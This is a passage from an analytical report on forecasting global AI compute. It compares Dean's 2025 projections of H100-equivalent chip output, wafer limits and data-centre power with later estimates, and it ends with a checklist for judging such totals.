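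The forecast for 2025 was also relatively easy, because by April the largest cloud companies had announced their spending for the year. Still, Dean's growth rate was a reasonable choice. Continuing Epoch AI's longer-term trend of 3.3-fold annual growth from 2024 would have given about 17 million H100e for 2025, roughly 25% too many. The more recent rate of 2.5 is close to Dean's 2.25, but the difference compounds to 37% over three years. Epoch AI has found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the lull before Rubin.

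### Why the 2027 figures differ

The gap for 2027 is much larger, and most of it comes from the choice of number format. Dean's unit is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and Dean projected Nvidia's GPUs from their 16-bit speeds. In that format, Rubin counts as about 4 H100s instead of 8.8.

Converting the capacity-limited projection to 16-bit speeds reduces Rubin's contribution from about 57 million H100e to 26 million and roughly halves AMD's. The total for 2027 falls from 90–98 million to about 58–62 million, a range centered on Dean's 60 million. The stock at the end of the year would be a little over 100 million, which also matches Dean's figure.

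This agreement also reflects offsetting errors. Dean expected chips made in 2027 to average 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area. Nvidia's projected mix averages about 1.8 times in 16-bit arithmetic. But Nvidia's packages would contain about 18 million dies of roughly the H100's size, and Google's would add about 10 million dies. The industry would therefore probably use more silicon than the 25 million H100-sized chips Dean expected.

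### The wafer assumption

Dean expected packaging and memory to limit output through 2027, and logic wafers to limit it only after that. Dean estimated that TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers in its N5 and N3 families in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips. AI used enough for only 2 million, or 3%. The 25 million chips forecast for 2027 would need 36% of that 2023 capacity.

Dean's estimate has held up fairly well. The four vendors' plans for 2027 would need about 1.8 million N3 and N5 wafers. If TSMC makes 2 million N3 wafers and keeps its N5 output at the late-2025 rate, those plans would use about 42% of the combined supply, slightly above Dean's upper limit of 40%.

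Dean mistakenly treated the N5 and N3 families as one pool. A chip designed for N3 can't use a spare N5 wafer, and most of the new accelerators need N3, so N3 ran short in 2026 while AI's share of the combined supply was still modest. Memory remains a slightly tighter limit than N3 in the 2027 projection, so Dean was probably right about the main bottleneck but wrong about how much spare wafer capacity there was. Forecasts that use Dean's method for 2027 or later should include a separate limit for N3.

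Newer forecasts give more weight to wafer supply. Enverus' *The Binding Constraint* (2026) argues that growth through 2030 depends mainly on installing new extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML, which print the finest circuits, and that moving existing capacity from phones to AI isn't enough. Dean expected wafer limits to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year after 2027.

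### Other forecasts for the whole market

The longer-range forecasts mostly use gigawatts. The main one from 2026 is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's place in AI. It builds on the AI Futures Project's work, so the two are not independent. An earlier draft of *Compute Forecast* gives the AI Futures Project's updated figure for 2030, which is about 30% below the one it published in 2025.

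| Forecast | Method | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | Chip area × performance per area | AI chips worldwide | 100 million H100e and 62 GW at end of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Extension of its AI 2027 work | AI computing worldwide | 435 GW by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, update | Slower growth because of supply bottlenecks | AI computing worldwide | 300 GW by 2030 |
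| Europe 2031 | Extends the update with a curve that levels off | AI computing worldwide | 373 GW by 2031 |
| International Energy Agency (IEA) | Electricity demand | All data centres | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| You's trend, extended | Quarterly sales grow 2.5 times a year | Main vendors, including Huawei | About 80 million H100e made in 2027 |
| Capacity-limited projection | Vendor plans checked against wafers, packaging and memory | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | 90–98 million H100e made in 2027 |

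The capacity-limited projection is higher than the extended trend even though it leaves out Huawei. This is because Rubin's high 8-bit rating raises computing power per package much faster than in earlier years. If Nvidia moved to Rubin more slowly, with Rubin making up 50% of packages instead of 70%, most of the gap would disappear.

The AI Futures Project's two figures for 2030 differ because they assume different growth after 2027. Dean's table has data centres adding 33 GW in 2027. If additions then grew at Dean's wafer-limited rate of 1.25 times a year, the total would reach only about 220 GW by the end of 2030. Even 300 GW therefore requires faster growth, and the original 435 GW must assume much faster growth. The project's newest scenario, *AI 2040*, doesn't resolve this difference because it is a policy recommendation, not a prediction.

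Europe 2031 checks its total against lithography capacity. It assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031, which could produce AI chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else. Since about 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, the forecast requires 343 GW of new chips, or about 40 to 44% of what the machines could make. The forecast therefore fits within lithography capacity, but the check doesn't cover packaging or memory, and replacing worn-out chips would require extra capacity.

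The total differs most from the forecast in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projects that electricity use by all data centres will grow from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The 2030 figure is equivalent to an average of 108 GW (950 TWh divided by 8,760 hours). If AI data centres had 300 GW of capacity in 2030 and used all of that electricity, leaving none for other computing, they would run at an average of only 36% of capacity.

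Some of the gap exists because the IEA's figures are for electricity used and the AI forecasts are for capacity, but the main cause is that they differ on growth. The IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple in five years, or grow about 25% a year, while Europe 2031 projects that AI capacity will grow more than tenfold by 2031. The IEA also says that bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. The two forecasts can't both be right about 2030, and recent chip sales fit the faster growth better. Sales of computing power are growing 2.5 times a year and efficiency is improving by about a third a year, so each year's new chips need almost 1.9 times as much electrical capacity as the previous year's.

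### From chips to gigawatts

To convert a chip total into power, a forecaster multiplies the number of each chip by its rated power and then allows for the rest of the data centre:

data-centre power = sum over chip types of (chips × rated power per chip) × overhead

The rated power, or thermal design power, is roughly the most that a chip can draw continuously. Servers, networking, cooling and power losses add to it, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre needs about twice the rated power of its chips. For the stock at the end of 2025, the calculation is:

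| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold through September 2025 | Epoch AI's units × rated power | 10.9 GW |
| Surplus Trainium2 chips in that data | 860,000 × 500 watts | −0.4 GW |
| Chips sold from October to December | 4.5 million H100e × 0.53 kW | +2.4 GW |
| Rated power of all chips | Sum of the above | 12.9 GW |
| Data-centre power for all chips sold | 12.9 GW × 2 | about 26 GW |
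| Data-centre power without the last quarter's chips | 10.5 GW × 2 | about 21 GW |

The last row is the better estimate of the capacity in use if installation takes one quarter.

A published power figure may cover only the chips, not the whole data centre. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the 15 million H100e counted by January required over 10 GW. That is the chips' rated power, so with an overhead of 2 the data centres needed over 20 GW. Europe 2031's figure of about 30 GW is for data-centre capacity at almost the same date. It is only slightly above the 26 GW calculated here, which would also be about 30 GW with an overhead of 2.3.

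OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, which provides a check on the overhead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100e, or about 1.1 kW each. At that rate, the 16 million H100e then running would have needed about 18 GW, reasonably close to 21 GW. OpenAI's fleet grew faster than the world's, so its chips are probably newer and more efficient. Epoch AI calculated the H100e figure from the power figure, so the check is not fully independent.

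Dean's forecast was much further off on power than on chips. It gave 15 GW for 2025, mainly because it assumed just 750 watts per H100e, while the calculation above implies almost 1.3 kW. Efficiency does improve quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) found that computing power per watt in large AI systems had grown by a factor of 1.34 a year. But Dean started from 1 kW for a complete H100 installation, while doubling the chip's rated 700 watts gives 1.4 kW.

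Counting data centres directly gives only a minimum for the world total, because many sites are small or hard to identify. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100e, less than 4% of the world's stock.

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 sites had about 12 million H100e in July, or roughly 27% of deployed computing power. Dividing the capacity by that share gives a world total of about 44 million H100e. But some of the sites are still under construction, and Epoch AI probably calculated the share from a chip-based world total. If so, the division only recovers the original chip estimate with an extra source of error, and it can't confirm a chip count.

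### When chips wait for power

The chips in the capacity-limited projection for 2027 would draw about 34 GW including their servers and networking, and cooling would raise that to perhaps 40 GW. That is more than all the AI chips sold through 2025 needed. The estimate assumes Google's new TPUs use as much power as Ironwood.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the construction time of a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years, while a chip takes well under a year from wafer to delivery. Construction of a site that has to be ready for chips in late 2027 should therefore have started by about late 2025. If grid connections or transformers are late, some chips will sit unused in warehouses or unfinished halls.

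Those chips still count as supply because the vendors have made and delivered them. A power shortage first reduces the number of chips running, so a forecaster should account for it in the installation lag, not in the vendor sum. It reduces supply only if buyers cancel or postpone orders and no one else takes the chips. Because memory and N3 capacity are so scarce, vendors could probably find other buyers in 2027 unless the power shortage were widespread.

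Limited power also gives operators a reason to remove working chips. One megawatt runs about 670 H100s with their servers, or 400 Rubins with the computing power of about 3,500 H100s. Replacing the H100s would therefore multiply a site's computing power by more than five without using more electricity. The usual assumption that old chips stay in service may become less accurate as a result, though those chips make up a small part of the total.

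### A checklist for someone else's total

- Is it one year's output or the stock? For 2025, these are about 14 million and 20 million H100e.
- Does it count all the chips that vendors have sold or only those that are running?
- Which number format does it use, and does it measure arithmetic speed at all? Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.
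- Do the gigawatts cover only the chips or the whole data centre? The difference is about a factor of two.
- Which vendors and countries does it include? Europe 2031 puts China's share of AI computing power at about 5% in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips are less efficient. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give about 10% for computing power that has arrived in China since 2022, so the treatment of ownership and location matters too.
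- When did the author last update the data? Totals from January 2026, for example, predate the Trainium2 correction.
- For a future year, what share of each vendor's output goes to its newest chip?
- Do the vendors' plans fit within the supply of N3 wafers, packaging and memory in the same year?
- Does a second source that agrees use its own data? Check whether it took its starting stock, prices or growth rates from the first.
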